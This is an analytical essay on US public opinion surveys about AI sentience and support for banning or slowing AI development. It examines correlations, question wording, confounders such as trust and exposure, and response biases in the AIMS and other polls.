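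A 2019 experiment tested how mentioning a personal sacrifice affects support for a ban. Dullaghan summarised some of its results in the online discussion of *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. About 26% of one group agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", while 18% of another group agreed when the statement continued "and will stop eating meat". The second group had more opponents (58% versus 37%) and fewer people with no opinion (24% versus 37%). Many people with no opinion apparently become opponents once they see how a ban would affect them, so it is risky to leave them out when estimating support for a ban in a real campaign.

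Other researchers asked the institute's slaughterhouse question again and got similar answers, and Rethink Priorities accepts that anyone who repeated the procedure probably would too. The dispute is over whether those answers show that people really want slaughterhouses banned. Fernandez and colleagues cite Dullaghan's study as a reason to treat the AIMS policy figures as uncertain, but they aren't quite right to say that the survey failed to replicate.

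Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-author of the AIMS reports, defended the Sentience Institute's approach in the same online discussion. Anthis argued that no wording is objectively correct, and that a simple statement often comes closest to what readers imagine when they see a poll result. Arguments also vary in how persuasive they are. In a 2021 survey, the institute gave respondents an argument for banning all animal farming, that it would reduce harm to humans and animals, and one against, that farming provides "the conventional meat consumers are used to eating". Average support for the ban was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, above the midpoint. Anthis warned that differences between the surveys make this a rough comparison. The institute's researchers had also written that in their 2017 survey, earlier questions might have affected later answers, and that they might have been wrong not to reverse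 the wording of more statements.

Anthis is right that Dullaghan's wording isn't neutral either, since it bases the case for a ban on the claim that killing animals is wrong, which most meat-eaters reject. But voters in a real referendum would hear arguments from both sides, and Dullaghan's question resembles that more closely than a bare statement does. The 2019 result is also hard to attribute to a choice of weak arguments, because the only addition was a consequence for the respondent.

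Support for banning sentient AI might withstand opposing arguments better than support for banning slaughterhouses. Most Americans eat meat, but few think they own a machine that can suffer, so a ban on sentient AI would seem to take nothing from them. Support could still fall if a campaign told people that the ban would delay new medicines or make their chatbot worse. No published AIMS survey has tested support for the ban against such arguments, so the 66% is better evidence of a general attitude than of how people would vote.

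The figures can still show whether belief in AI sentience goes with support for restrictions, even if that support is weak. If a tougher question lowered everyone's support by the same amount, the gap between believers and non-believers would stay the same. Thoughtless answers are a bigger problem, because when people choose at random, their answers about a ban are unrelated to their beliefs, which moves the correlation closer to zero.

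### Support for restrictions in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September. The pollsters drew participants from a panel whose members are recruited by random sampling instead of volunteering. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both main parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans doing so.

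In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 48.9% said that AI development was too fast, 15 points fewer than in the AP-NORC poll three years later. Much of the apparent increase may come from the answer options, because 18.6% of AIMS respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three views about pace. Among AIMS respondents who gave a view, 60% said "too fast".

Safety rules are even more popular. Besides the 86% who would require independent standards, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. When support is this high, people who believe AI is sentient can't support a policy much more than everyone else does, though they could support it much less. If believers are 17% of the public and 86% of everyone supports a policy, support among non-believers must be between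 about 83% and 100%, but support among believers could be anywhere from about 18% to 100%. A question that divides people more evenly, such as whether to stop or merely slow development, could show a large difference in either direction.

The main findings of the AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and CBS polls are about pace, safety, control and harm, not whether AI can feel. They show that restrictions were popular in the autumn of 2026, but not whether people who think AI is sentient supported them more. People's worries may also have little to do with AI minds. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone who mainly fears what other people will do with AI has a reason to want it restricted whether or not it is sentient.

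## How belief and support go together in the survey data

In AIMS, people who see more mind in AI are slightly less likely to support bans. The main figures come from a 2025 paper by Pauketat and colleagues on what people expect of a future with sentient AI. They pooled the 2,401 respondents to the 2021 and 2023 main surveys. The table shows how four measures correlate with the ban index, which averages support for three global bans.

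| Measure | What respondents judged | Correlation with the ban index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | How far current AI experiences emotions, has feelings, thinks analytically and is rational | −0.12 | −0.16 to −0.08 |
| Belief in spirits | Whether artificial beings contain a spirit, and whether human, natural and artificial spirits can interact | −0.12 | −0.16 to −0.08 |
| Anthropomorphism | How far robots have consciousness, computers a mind of their own, AIs intentions and digital simulations emotions | −0.07 | −0.11 to −0.03 |
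| Perceived threat | Whether AI may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations | 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.50 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for any of these links. But the three negative results are closer to one finding than to three, because people who see a mind in AI also tend to believe in machine spirits and to score high on anthropomorphism. The correlations between these three measures range from 0.59 to 0.75.

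A correlation of −0.12 means that mind perception accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the ban index. The average mind perception score was 46 out of 100, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 24. People who give AI a score of 70 average about 0.4 points lower on the 1-to-7 ban index than people who give it 22, a gap of about two standard deviations in mind perception. A gap of two standard deviations in perceived threat goes with a ban index score 1.6 points higher. Perceived threat accounts for about 22% of the variation in the ban index, roughly 15 times as much as mind perception.

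Careless or inconsistent answers make correlations look weaker than they are, but probably not by much here. Both scores are fairly reliable, meaning people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. The standard correction for unreliability changes the correlation only from −0.12 to about −0.14.

The contrast with perceived threat may be somewhat exaggerated. Respondents judged the threat statements and the bans on the same scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so anyone inclined to agree with statements would score high on both. They rated AI minds on sliders from 0 to 100, so this bias should affect those ratings less. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports a rough check on the 2023 supplement. If one general habit of answering shaped all the responses, a single statistical factor would explain most of the variation in them. It explained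 37%, below the conventional warning level of 50%, although Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't rule the problem out.

### Which belief and which ban?

The figure of −0.12 relates support for banning sentient AI to mind perception scores, not to belief that AI is sentient. Half of each score comes from ratings of thinking and rationality, so the negative link could come mostly from people who consider AI clever. If so, people who think AI has feelings might be just as likely as anyone else to support a ban.

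The anthropomorphism scale has more to do with sentience than its name suggests, since it covers only machines and two of its four questions are about consciousness and emotions. Yet it has the weakest link with the ban index. The gap between −0.07 and −0.12 is small but unlikely to be chance, because the same people answered both sets of questions and their answers were closely related. So there is no sign that the negative link gets stronger as the questions get closer to consciousness. However, the scale also asks about intentions and having a mind of one's own, which some people may find alarming in a machine.

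The ban index has a similar problem, because two of its three bans concern altered humans. Its reliability implies that support for any one ban has an average correlation of about 0.69 with support for another, and of about −0.11 with mind perception. The correlation with mind perception could still differ from ban to ban. For example, the published index would look the same if mind perception had no correlation with support for banning sentient AI and a correlation of −0.16 with support for each of the other two bans.

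### Moral concern and the two clusters

In the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between the ban index and moral concern for sentient AI. Some people might support the bans to prevent machines from suffering, but if this were the usual motive, supporters should care more than other people about how AI is treated. Support for the bans was correlated with perceived threat, and people who felt threatened were also more likely to say that AI should be subservient to humans.

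The pooled data include another test. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread, and predicted how people would treat it.

| Forecast about a world with sentient AI | Correlation with the ban index | Correlation with mind perception |
|---|---|---|
| People exploit AIs for their labour | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| People treat AIs cruelly | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| It is important to reduce the share of unhappy AIs | −0.06 | 0.44 |
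| AI welfare is an important social issue | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | −0.14 | 0.51 |

People who see a mind in AI are much more likely to expect cruelty and to think AI will need advocates. Supporters of the bans are no more likely than opponents to expect cruelty, and slightly less likely to think AI will need advocates. This is evidence against compassion as the main reason for supporting the bans. It doesn't rule out that a minority support them out of compassion, because the correlation could be zero if some people who expect cruelty want a ban while others who expect it are keen on AI and oppose one.

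In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found two clusters of attitudes. The risk cluster consists of the ban index, perceived threat and a measure of existential risk, meaning the danger that AI could drive humanity extinct or escape its control. The morality cluster consists of seeing a mind in language models, concern for the treatment of AI in general and of language models in particular, trust in AI, and positive emotions towards it such as awe and compassion. Attitudes within each cluster tended to rise together, and people who scored high on one cluster tended to score lower on the other. Support for a "bill of rights" for sentient AI went with the morality cluster, so people who wanted bans were generally less keen on it.

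*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses the same respondents and reports how strong some of these links are. It combines the threat statements with a statement about human extinction, and uses its own set of three bans instead of the ban index.

| | Support for bans | Support for slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.38 | −0.46 |

Trust in AI had a correlation of −0.43 with perceived risk, so an attitude from the morality cluster can have a fairly strong negative link with support for restrictions. Seeing a mind in AI has a much weaker link with that support, at least in the main surveys. Trust is therefore a better predictor of support for a ban than belief that AI has a mind.

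Pauketat and colleagues write that more caution went with less moral consideration of AI in every AIMS wave. That overstates the 2021 result. The ban index that year was unrelated to moral concern and was negatively related only to the forecasts about welfare and advocacy. A change in wording may explain why the trade-off was clearer in 2023. The main survey has statements such as "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong", but the supplement's statements leave out the word "sentient". A person who wants a ban may well agree that torturing a sentient machine would be wrong, but see nothing wrong with mistreating a machine that feels nothing.

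But wording can't be the whole explanation. The supplement also asked what people should do *if* a language model develops the capacity to suffer, and people more concerned about this also tended to support the bans less. The supplement's early questions about risk may have led people to see safety and kindness to AI as competing aims. It also used a different sample.

In the 2021 survey, people who said that most of those important to them think AI can't have feelings were more likely to support the bans, after adjustment for other traits. This fits the negative link between mind perception and support for the bans. But the same people reported more moral concern for AI, which is hard to reconcile with having a social circle that denies AI has feelings. Pauketat and colleagues caution that they measured these perceived views with a single statement.

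### The supplement's mind perception score

The supplement's mind perception score averages ratings of 14 capacities in current large language models. Three of these are being friendly with humans, upholding human values and maintaining human-safe goals. They describe good behaviour, which a person can lack without having any less of a mind.

Saying that language models maintain human-safe goals is close to saying that they aren't harmful, so people who say this are likely to report little perceived threat and may see less need for a ban. The negative link between this score and the risk cluster is therefore partly due to overlap in what the survey items measure.

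Suppose two people agree about the other 11 capacities, but one trusts language models and rates them 90 on each of the three kinds of good behaviour, while the other distrusts them and rates them 10. Their mind perception scores will differ by 17 points, even though they agree about whether language models think or feel.

The main survey's score correlates negatively with the ban index (−0.12) even though it includes no statements about friendliness or safe goals, so the flaw in the supplement can't explain that result. Because of the flaw, though, the supplement adds less support for the finding than a second survey normally would.

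Pauketat and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for sets of items that people tend to rate alike, and found three. The averages in brackets come from Anthis and colleagues.

| Factor | Capacities and average ratings out of 100 | Share of variation in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-relational | Thinking analytically (58), being friendly with humans (51), being rational (48), situational awareness (46), maintaining human-safe goals (46), controlling themselves (45), upholding human values (42), understanding human values (42), self-awareness (41) | 39% |
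| Self-direction | Seeking power (44), having their own motivations (43), deciding their own goals (42), and self-awareness again | 22% |
| Affective-experiential | Experiencing emotions (33), having feelings (32) | 12% |

Only two of the 14 capacities in the score, emotions and feelings, are close to sentience as AIMS defines it. Most of the others are about whether language models are capable and well behaved. A single-factor model also fitted the ratings badly, which is a reason not to average all 14 capacities.

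The self-direction items may relate differently to policy views. Someone who thinks that language models seek power has an obvious reason to fear them and want them banned. Ratings of power-seeking were closely tied to the self-direction factor (a loading of 0.86, where 1 would be a very close connection and 0 none) but barely to the cognitive-relational factor (−0.11). People who see AI as self-directed might therefore be more supportive of bans, and people who see it as friendly might be less supportive. Averaging the two kinds of rating would partly cancel out these links. Pauketat and colleagues suggest studying how perceptions of self-direction relate to fears about AI, but the correlations they report are for the whole score.

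In the factor analysis, people who rated language models as rational also tended to rate them as friendly and safe. Two of the main survey's four items are about rationality and analytical thinking, so some of the −0.12 correlation may reflect a good opinion of AI, even though none of the items mentions friendliness or safety. Separate correlations for the two thinking items and the two feeling items would help settle this.

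### Why comparing groups is misleading

In AIMS, belief in current sentience and support for the ban were both lower on Prolific than on the usual panels, which can seem to contradict the negative link.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024, usual panels | 2024, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say some existing AI is sentient (unweighted) | 16% | 18% | 17% | 11% |
| Average mind perception | 45.5 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 40.6 |
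| Support a ban on sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 66% | 57% |

Drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals like these is known as the ecological fallacy. The example below keeps the real 2024 totals but uses invented figures for how believers and everyone else divide. (For simplicity, it ignores people with no opinion on the ban.)

| Out of 100 people | Usual panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
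| Believers who support the ban | 10 of 17 (59%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Everyone else who supports the ban | 56 of 83 (67%) | 52 of 89 (58%) |
| Total support | 66% | 57% |

In both samples, believers support the ban less than everyone else does, yet overall support is higher in the sample with more believers. This can happen because something else lowers support among nearly everyone on Prolific, whatever they believe about sentience.

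The link between mind perception and support for bans among individuals (−0.12) is also far too weak to show up in a comparison like this. Average mind perception was about 5 points lower on Prolific. If that link were the only influence, the ban index would have been about 0.04 points higher there, but Pauketat and colleagues found that it was 0.31 points lower. Perceived threat was also lower on Prolific (4.47 compared with 4.72), which fits the strong link between threat and support for bans.

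Changes over time have the same limitation. Support for banning sentient AI rose by about eight percentage points between 2021 and 2024, while the share of people who said that AI was sentient barely changed. Growing belief in current sentience therefore can't account for the rise. But the two views could still be related among individuals, because support could have risen equally among believers and non-believers.

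Mind perception doesn't consistently track support for the ban either. Both rose between 2021 and 2023, but mind perception then fell while support kept rising. Looking at only one period could therefore suggest either that seeing a mind in AI makes people want to ban it or the opposite. The share of people who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7% between 2021 and 2023. This is consistent with fear driving support for bans, but much else happened in that period, including the release of ChatGPT.

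### The search for distinct groups of people

A weak overall correlation could hide groups who think about AI differently. For example, some people might want bans because they fear AI, and others because they pity it. Mendelová (2023) looked for such groups in the 2021 AIMS data for a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*. The thesis used latent class analysis, which assumes that a few hidden groups produce the patterns in people's answers and estimates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group.

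Mendelová analysed six sets of questions separately. One set combined the three bans in the ban index with three that would protect AI, such as a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. The analysis separated people who chose moderate answers, people who mostly had no opinion, and people who chose the extremes at both ends of the scale. These groups differ in how they use the scale, with no clear difference in what they want banned. The analysis did not find one group supporting bans out of fear and another out of compassion, although this set of questions was well suited to finding them. Repeating the analysis gave the same result, and no other number of groups made more sense.

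This is a reason for caution about every correlation that involves the bans. If answering habits are the most visible pattern in people's responses, they may be obscuring real differences of opinion. Researchers might still find those differences with a method that accounts for the habits.

Mendelová left the bans out of the final analysis, which combined the results from the other five sets and produced three groups:

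- The largest, with 38% of respondents, is the oldest and has the least contact with AI. Its members tend to see AI as dangerous, but disagree with each other about protecting it.
- Another 33% are younger on average. They generally favour protecting AI from harm but not giving it legal rights.
- The remaining 28% use and own AI the most. They strongly support safeguards for sentient AI, although many are unsure whether particular ways of harming it are wrong.

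The groups were defined without using the questions about bans or current sentience, so they can't show how support for bans and belief that AI is sentient go together. The first group can't be equated with supporters of bans, or the last with people who believe AI is sentient.

In the thesis's one simple comparison involving belief in current sentience, 7% of people who never interacted with AI thought it was sentient, compared with 43% of those who interacted with it monthly and 30% of those who did so daily. Belief rises and then falls as interaction becomes more frequent, which a single correlation would not show. The relationship between belief and support for a ban could follow a similar pattern.

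### The missing table

Nobody appears to have published support for a ban or for slowing AI broken down by whether people answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked if any existing AI is sentient. Anthis and colleagues report answers to the sentience and ban questions, but only as totals for the whole sample.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* left mind perception and belief in sentience out of its analysis, so there isn't even an indirect estimate of how either relates to support for slowing AI. Support for bans has a correlation of 0.64 with support for slowing AI and −0.12 with mind perception, but those two figures are compatible with any correlation from −0.84 to 0.69 between mind perception and support for slowing AI. The extremes are implausible, but a modest positive correlation is quite possible.

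Anyone could produce the missing table from the public AIMS data. The 2023 main survey and the 2024 survey on the usual panels would supply roughly these numbers of people:

| Is any existing AI sentient? | Respondents | Approximate margin of error for their support for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 | ±5 points |
| No | 990 | ±3 points |
| Not sure | 870 | ±3 points |

For each row, the analyst would report the percentages who support the ban on sentient AI, oppose it and have no opinion. The "no opinion" percentage matters because people who are unsure about sentience may also be more likely to have no opinion about the ban. The ban index scores "No opinion" as 4, which is below the average, so these people could look less supportive than others when they are undecided.

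Believers and non-believers may differ only slightly in their support for a ban. If people who answer "yes" have mind perception scores about 24 points higher than people who answer "no", a correlation of −0.12 would imply that their support for a ban is four to five percentage points lower. The margin of error for that difference would be nearly six points with the two surveys above, and about four with the 2021 survey and the 2023 supplement added, so the difference might be only just detectable even in the combined data. A much larger difference would be easy to detect, and would suggest that answering "yes" involves something that the mind perception score doesn't measure.

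The supplement has enough data for a similar table on slowing AI, with separate columns for public campaigns and government regulation. A table for belief that ChatGPT is sentient is also possible, but only about 110 people said it was, so the margin of error for their support would be eight or nine points.

The most useful table would combine the questions about current and possible sentience, with a separate row for people who think AI isn't sentient yet but could be. If this group supports the ban most strongly, then taking AI sentience seriously could go with wanting a ban, even though people who see more mind in today's AI tend to support one slightly less.

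## Other traits that could explain the link

Another trait could be producing the correlation of −0.12 between mind perception and the ban index, but only if it is related to both. If both relationships are weak, the trait can't explain much of the correlation.

### How much one trait can explain

A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related among people who are alike on a third. If M is mind perception, B is the ban index and T is the third trait, the formula is

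partial correlation = [r(M,B) − r(M,T) × r(B,T)] ÷ √{[1 − r(M,T)²] × [1 − r(B,T)²]}

The product r(M,T) × r(B,T) is the correlation the trait would produce if mind perception and the ban index had no other connection. The formula subtracts this from the observed correlation, then rescales the result because people who are alike on T also vary less in M and B.

In the pooled 2021 and 2023 data, Pauketat and colleagues found that AI exposure correlated at 0.40 with mind perception and −0.08 with the ban index. Exposure alone would therefore produce a correlation of −0.032 between mind perception and the ban index, but the observed correlation was −0.12. By this calculation, controlling for exposure weakens the correlation from −0.12 to −0.096.

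| Trait held constant | Correlation with mind perception | Correlation with ban index | Product | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | −0.12 |
| Conservative political orientation | −0.05 | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| AI exposure | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Belief in spirits | 0.59 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Perceived threat | −0.15 | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

The published correlations have only two decimal places, so each partial correlation could be off by about 0.01.

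When a regression holds both exposure and politics constant, the standardised coefficient for mind perception is about −0.10. This means that people one standard deviation higher in mind perception score about 0.10 standard deviations lower on the ban index. The expected gap on the 1-to-7 index between people who rate AI minds at 70 and those who rate them at 22 shrinks from about 0.4 points to 0.35. With 2,401 respondents, the coefficient's margin of error is about 0.04, so chance is still unlikely to explain the remaining link.

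A trait could explain the whole link only if its correlations with mind perception and the ban index had a product of −0.12, for example if they were −0.35 and 0.35 respectively. For both exposure and politics, the product is far from −0.12.

### AI exposure

AIMS measures exposure by averaging people's answers to two questions. One asks how often they interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and choose their own behaviour. The other asks how often they read or watch anything about robots and AI, including product descriptions, films and academic papers. The answers correlate at 0.57, so some people do much more of one than the other.

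Exposure accounts for about a quarter of the link between mind perception and the ban index, but it could matter more for support for slowing AI. In the 2023 supplement, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that exposure correlated at −0.21 with support for slowing AI and at −0.12 with support for bans. If exposure was as closely related to mind perception in the supplement as in the main surveys, it would produce a correlation of about −0.08 between mind perception and support for slowing AI.

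In the 2021 survey, owning a robot or AI device predicted neither mind perception nor the ban index after the researchers adjusted for other traits. The two-question exposure score predicted five of the six attitudes in the same analysis. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that stories and information about AI may shape opinion more than owning a device does.

In the 2024 comparison of the usual panels with Prolific, Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between the samples came from each trait. Prolific respondents had more frequent exposure to AI, which tended to raise their mind perception and lower their ban index scores. But they had also had more of the experiences on the survey's list, such as talking to an AI or reading a book about AI ethics, and together these appear to have slightly raised both scores. Frequent exposure would therefore make the link between mind perception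 and support for bans more negative, while the listed experiences would make it slightly more positive.

Adjusting for exposure has two other weaknesses. In Mendelová's data, belief that AI is currently sentient rose with interaction and then fell among daily users, and a standard regression would miss that pattern because it assumes a straight line. Also, if seeing a mind in AI keeps people using it, adjusting for exposure removes some of the belief's influence on support for restrictions.

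### Political orientation

In the pooled data, conservatives were more likely than liberals to support the bans but saw only slightly less mind in AI. Politics therefore makes the link only about 0.01 more negative.

The relationship between politics and support for restricting AI depends on the policy. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, conservatism predicted support for bans (a standardised coefficient of 0.11, after adjustment for other demographic traits and exposure) but not for slowing AI (0.02). This relationship may also have changed since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. This doesn't prove a reversal, because party is not the same as ideology, and thinking AI is developing too fast is not the same as supporting bans. But if liberals now want AI slowed more than conservatives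 do, and still see slightly more mind in it, politics would make the link between seeing mind in AI and wanting it slowed more positive.

Even the small relationship between politics and mind perception may not be stable. The 2024 comparison suggests that conservatives saw slightly more mind in AI, not less, with other traits held constant. These relationships are too weak for politics to explain much of the link in either direction.

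### Age and gender

Real age differences are too small to produce the whole link between mind perception and support for a ban, the way age did in the invented example earlier. Bullock and colleagues found that older people were slightly more supportive of bans (0.07) and of slowing AI (0.10). The 2024 comparison suggests that older people see somewhat less mind in AI, so age probably makes the link more negative. But even if age correlated at −0.3 with mind perception, it would contribute only about −0.02 (−0.3 × 0.07) to the link with support for bans.

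Women were more supportive than men of bans (0.17) and of slowing AI (0.14). To explain the link, gender would also need to be substantially related to mind perception. If women saw less mind in AI than men did, with a correlation of −0.1, gender would contribute −0.02 to the link. If women saw more, gender would make the negative link look weaker than it is. The 2024 comparison can't show whether women see more or less mind in AI, because both samples were about half female.

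Education is even less likely to explain the link, because it had almost no relationship with support for either policy, at least after adjustment for income, age and the other demographic traits.

### Religion

Religious affiliation, devotion and belief in spirits could each affect the link differently. A person can belong to a church without praying, or believe in spirits without belonging to any religion. The AIMS survey has questions on affiliation and spirits in machines, but not on how devout people are.

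In Pauketat and colleagues' 2025 regressions, non-religious people were slightly more likely than religious people to predict that humans would exploit sentient AI for its labour (coefficient 0.05) and treat it cruelly (0.08), and that AI would need advocates (0.04). The regressions adjusted for mind perception, politics and exposure. These results concern forecasts, so they don't show whether religious people are more likely to want bans. In their 2023 supplement, being religious was among the most consistent predictors of attitudes to AI, along with age, gender, politics and exposure.

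Outside AIMS, Americans with no religious affiliation have supported developing AI more than Christians have, by about 0.16 standard deviations after adjusting for other traits. Being a born-again Christian made no clear further difference. If affiliation is related to support for bans in a similar way, religious people should support bans slightly more, but the correlation would be below 0.1. Affiliation could then explain only a small part of the link, even if it were closely related to mind perception.

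Religious devotion might matter more. People who believe that God gives souls only to humans have a reason to deny that machines have minds, and perhaps to oppose robot-human hybrids as well, which would make the link more negative. Other religious people may find it natural to attribute inner lives to things that aren't human. If they also distrust new technology, they would make the link more positive.

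The AIMS score for belief in spirits can't replace a measure of religious affiliation or devotion, because both of its statements mention artificial beings and a devout Christian might reject both. People who score high see more mind in AI and are slightly less likely to support the bans, whereas religiously affiliated people are probably more likely to support them.

Holding belief in spirits constant halves the link, but this is weak evidence that belief in spirits explains it. Saying that a machine contains a spirit is close to saying that it has a mind, so the adjustment may remove part of the belief in AI sentience itself. A question about human souls or life after death would be a better test because it wouldn't mention machines.

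Religion and AI exposure may not be separate explanations. Researchers have found that religion has declined more in countries and metropolitan regions with more exposure to robots and AI, and among individuals with more exposure. If the exposure causes the decline, some of what looks like an effect of religion could be an effect of AI exposure.

### General anxiety about technology

Some people find most new technology unsettling. They might support almost any ban on AI and also avoid AI or deny that it has a mind, which would produce a negative link between belief in AI sentience and support for restrictions. But their unease could instead lead them to imagine that machines have hostile minds, which would make the link positive.

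Psychologists have several questionnaires for such traits. The Computer Anxiety Rating Scale measures discomfort with computers, while the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and the AI Anxiety Scale cover more specific fears. The robot scale would be a poor choice here because it includes a statement about feeling uneasy if robots really had emotions. Agreeing with that statement is close to supporting a ban on sentient AI, so adjusting for the scale could remove the attitude that the analyst wants to explain.

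*P(doom) versus AI optimism* used a more general measure, affinity for technology interaction, or how readily people engage with technical systems. US participants viewed AI's large-scale impact more favourably if they had more of this affinity, were less neurotic (less prone to worry and low moods) or were less lonely. These results don't show how the same traits relate to seeing a mind in AI. Loneliness, for example, would make the link more positive if lonely people were both warier of AI and more likely to see a mind in it.

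AIMS included no scale of general technology anxiety, so nobody can adjust for it using the published data. Such anxiety would need to be a fairly strong influence to matter much. Even if it correlated with the ban index at 0.47, as perceived threat does, it would also need a correlation of about −0.26 with mind perception to account for the whole link.

AIMS doesn't measure how much people expect to gain from AI either. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which included a 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults, examined whether perceived benefit and cultural values influence attitudes. People who expect AI to cure diseases or improve their working lives have a reason to oppose bans, and may also be more impressed by its apparent intelligence. Since half of the mind perception score concerns thinking and rationality, perceived benefit could make the link more negative for reasons unrelated to sentience.

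### Why perceived threat is a poor substitute

The three AIMS statements on perceived threat are all about harm from robots and AIs, so they are a poor substitute for a measure of technology anxiety. AIMS has good data on threat, and the two presumably rise together, but a software engineer who loves technology could agree strongly with all three statements, and someone who dreads each new phone might never have thought about AI.

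Believing AI is sentient may also affect how threatened people feel by it. Threat is a confounder if it makes people reluctant to credit AI with a mind, but a mediator if seeing a mind in AI makes it feel less threatening. The same correlations fit both accounts.

In a regression with only mind perception and threat as predictors, the standardised coefficient is about −0.05 for mind perception and 0.46 for threat. The two predictors correlate at −0.15, so the part of the link that runs through threat is −0.15 × 0.46, or −0.07. Adding the remaining −0.05 gives the original −0.12. An analyst should discard the −0.07 as misleading if threat is a confounder. But if threat is a mediator, the −0.07 is more than half of the effect, and discarding it will lead the analyst to conclude that seeing a mind in AI hardly matters.

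Adjusting for a mediator, such as perceived threat, can also introduce a new error. Suppose that seeing a mind in AI reduces perceived threat, and that general anxiety increases both perceived threat and support for bans. If two people feel equally threatened but one sees more of a mind in AI, something else must be raising that person's sense of threat. It may well be anxiety, which would also increase their support for bans. Comparing the two would therefore make seeing a mind in AI appear to increase support for bans more, or reduce it less, than it does.

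The link is best reported both with and without adjustment for threat. It is negative either way, but the adjusted figure estimates the effect of mind perception only if threat came before mind perception.

### Trust in AI, companies and government

Trust could explain more of the link than any of the demographic traits. People who trust AI are less supportive of bans, and in the supplement they also saw more mind in language models. Bullock and colleagues measured three kinds of trust:

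- **Trust in AI** is average agreement with statements of trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.
- **Trust in companies** combines trust in the companies behind AI with belief that developers put safety before profit and can control all current and future versions of their systems.
- **Trust in government** combines trust in governments with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone could therefore score fairly high by thinking that governments are powerful but not trustworthy.

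They used these measures and perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI and for their own set of three bans. They estimated the equations for the two policies together, using a method called seemingly unrelated regressions. This makes the estimates more precise when people who support one policy more than predicted also tend to support the other more than predicted.

The first regression model included only demographic traits, politics and AI exposure, which explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% of the variation in support for bans. The second model added trust, and the third added perceived risk. The table shows the standardised coefficients for 1,098 respondents.

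| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for both policies. Adding it to the model more than halves the coefficient of trust in AI for bans, and trust in companies no longer predicts support for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trusting companies may matter mainly because it makes AI seem less risky. Risk would then mediate the effect of trust, but fear of AI may instead lead people to distrust the companies that build it, and these data can't show which explanation is right.

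The result for government trust shows how much adjustment can change a link. Bullock and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the question directly about trust in governments. Before adjustment, people who trusted governments were less supportive of bans (a correlation of −0.20). After adjustment for other kinds of trust and for demographic traits, they were slightly more supportive (a coefficient of 0.09). The sign changed because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies (0.68) and AI itself (0.62), and trust in AI goes with opposition to bans. Trust in governments therefore goes with support for regulation among people with similar levels of trust in companies and in AI, but not in the public as a whole.

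The same could be true of mind perception. Trust in AI has a correlation of −0.38 with support for bans. If it also had a correlation of 0.32 with mind perception, trust alone would produce a correlation of −0.12 between mind perception and support for bans, the same as in the main surveys. If trust's correlation with mind perception were stronger, then among people who trust AI equally, those who see more mind in it could be slightly *more* supportive of bans.

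Nobody appears to have published this test. Bullock and colleagues didn't include mind perception or religion in their models, and the main AIMS surveys have no comparable questions about trust. The supplement contains the necessary answers, but an analyst would need to use only the ratings of emotions and feelings, because the full score overlaps with trust. Even then, trust could be a mediator if seeing feelings in AI leads people to trust it.

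Trust also helps explain how AI exposure relates to views on restricting AI. Without trust in the models, people with more exposure were slightly less supportive of bans (−0.06, not significant). Among people with the same levels of trust, those with more exposure were slightly more supportive (0.09). Frequent users therefore seem to oppose bans because they trust AI. For slowing AI, one published table lists a coefficient of 0.16 for exposure in the model that includes risk. This is probably a copying error, since the coefficient and its test statistic are identical to those for government trust, and the version with the single trust question gives −0.03.

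### The habit of agreeing, and careless answers

Members of online panels usually earn a small reward for each survey, so some have a reason to finish quickly by agreeing with everything. A few such people can create a positive link between believing AI is sentient and supporting a ban, even if the two are unrelated among everyone else.

Suppose 1,000 people answer carefully. Of these, 150 say that some AI is sentient and 850 don't, and 60% of each group support a ban. Another 50 people answer yes to every question.

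| | Careful respondents who support the ban | All respondents who support the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Say AI is sentient | 90 of 150 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Don't say AI is sentient | 510 of 850 (60%) | 510 of 850 (60%) |

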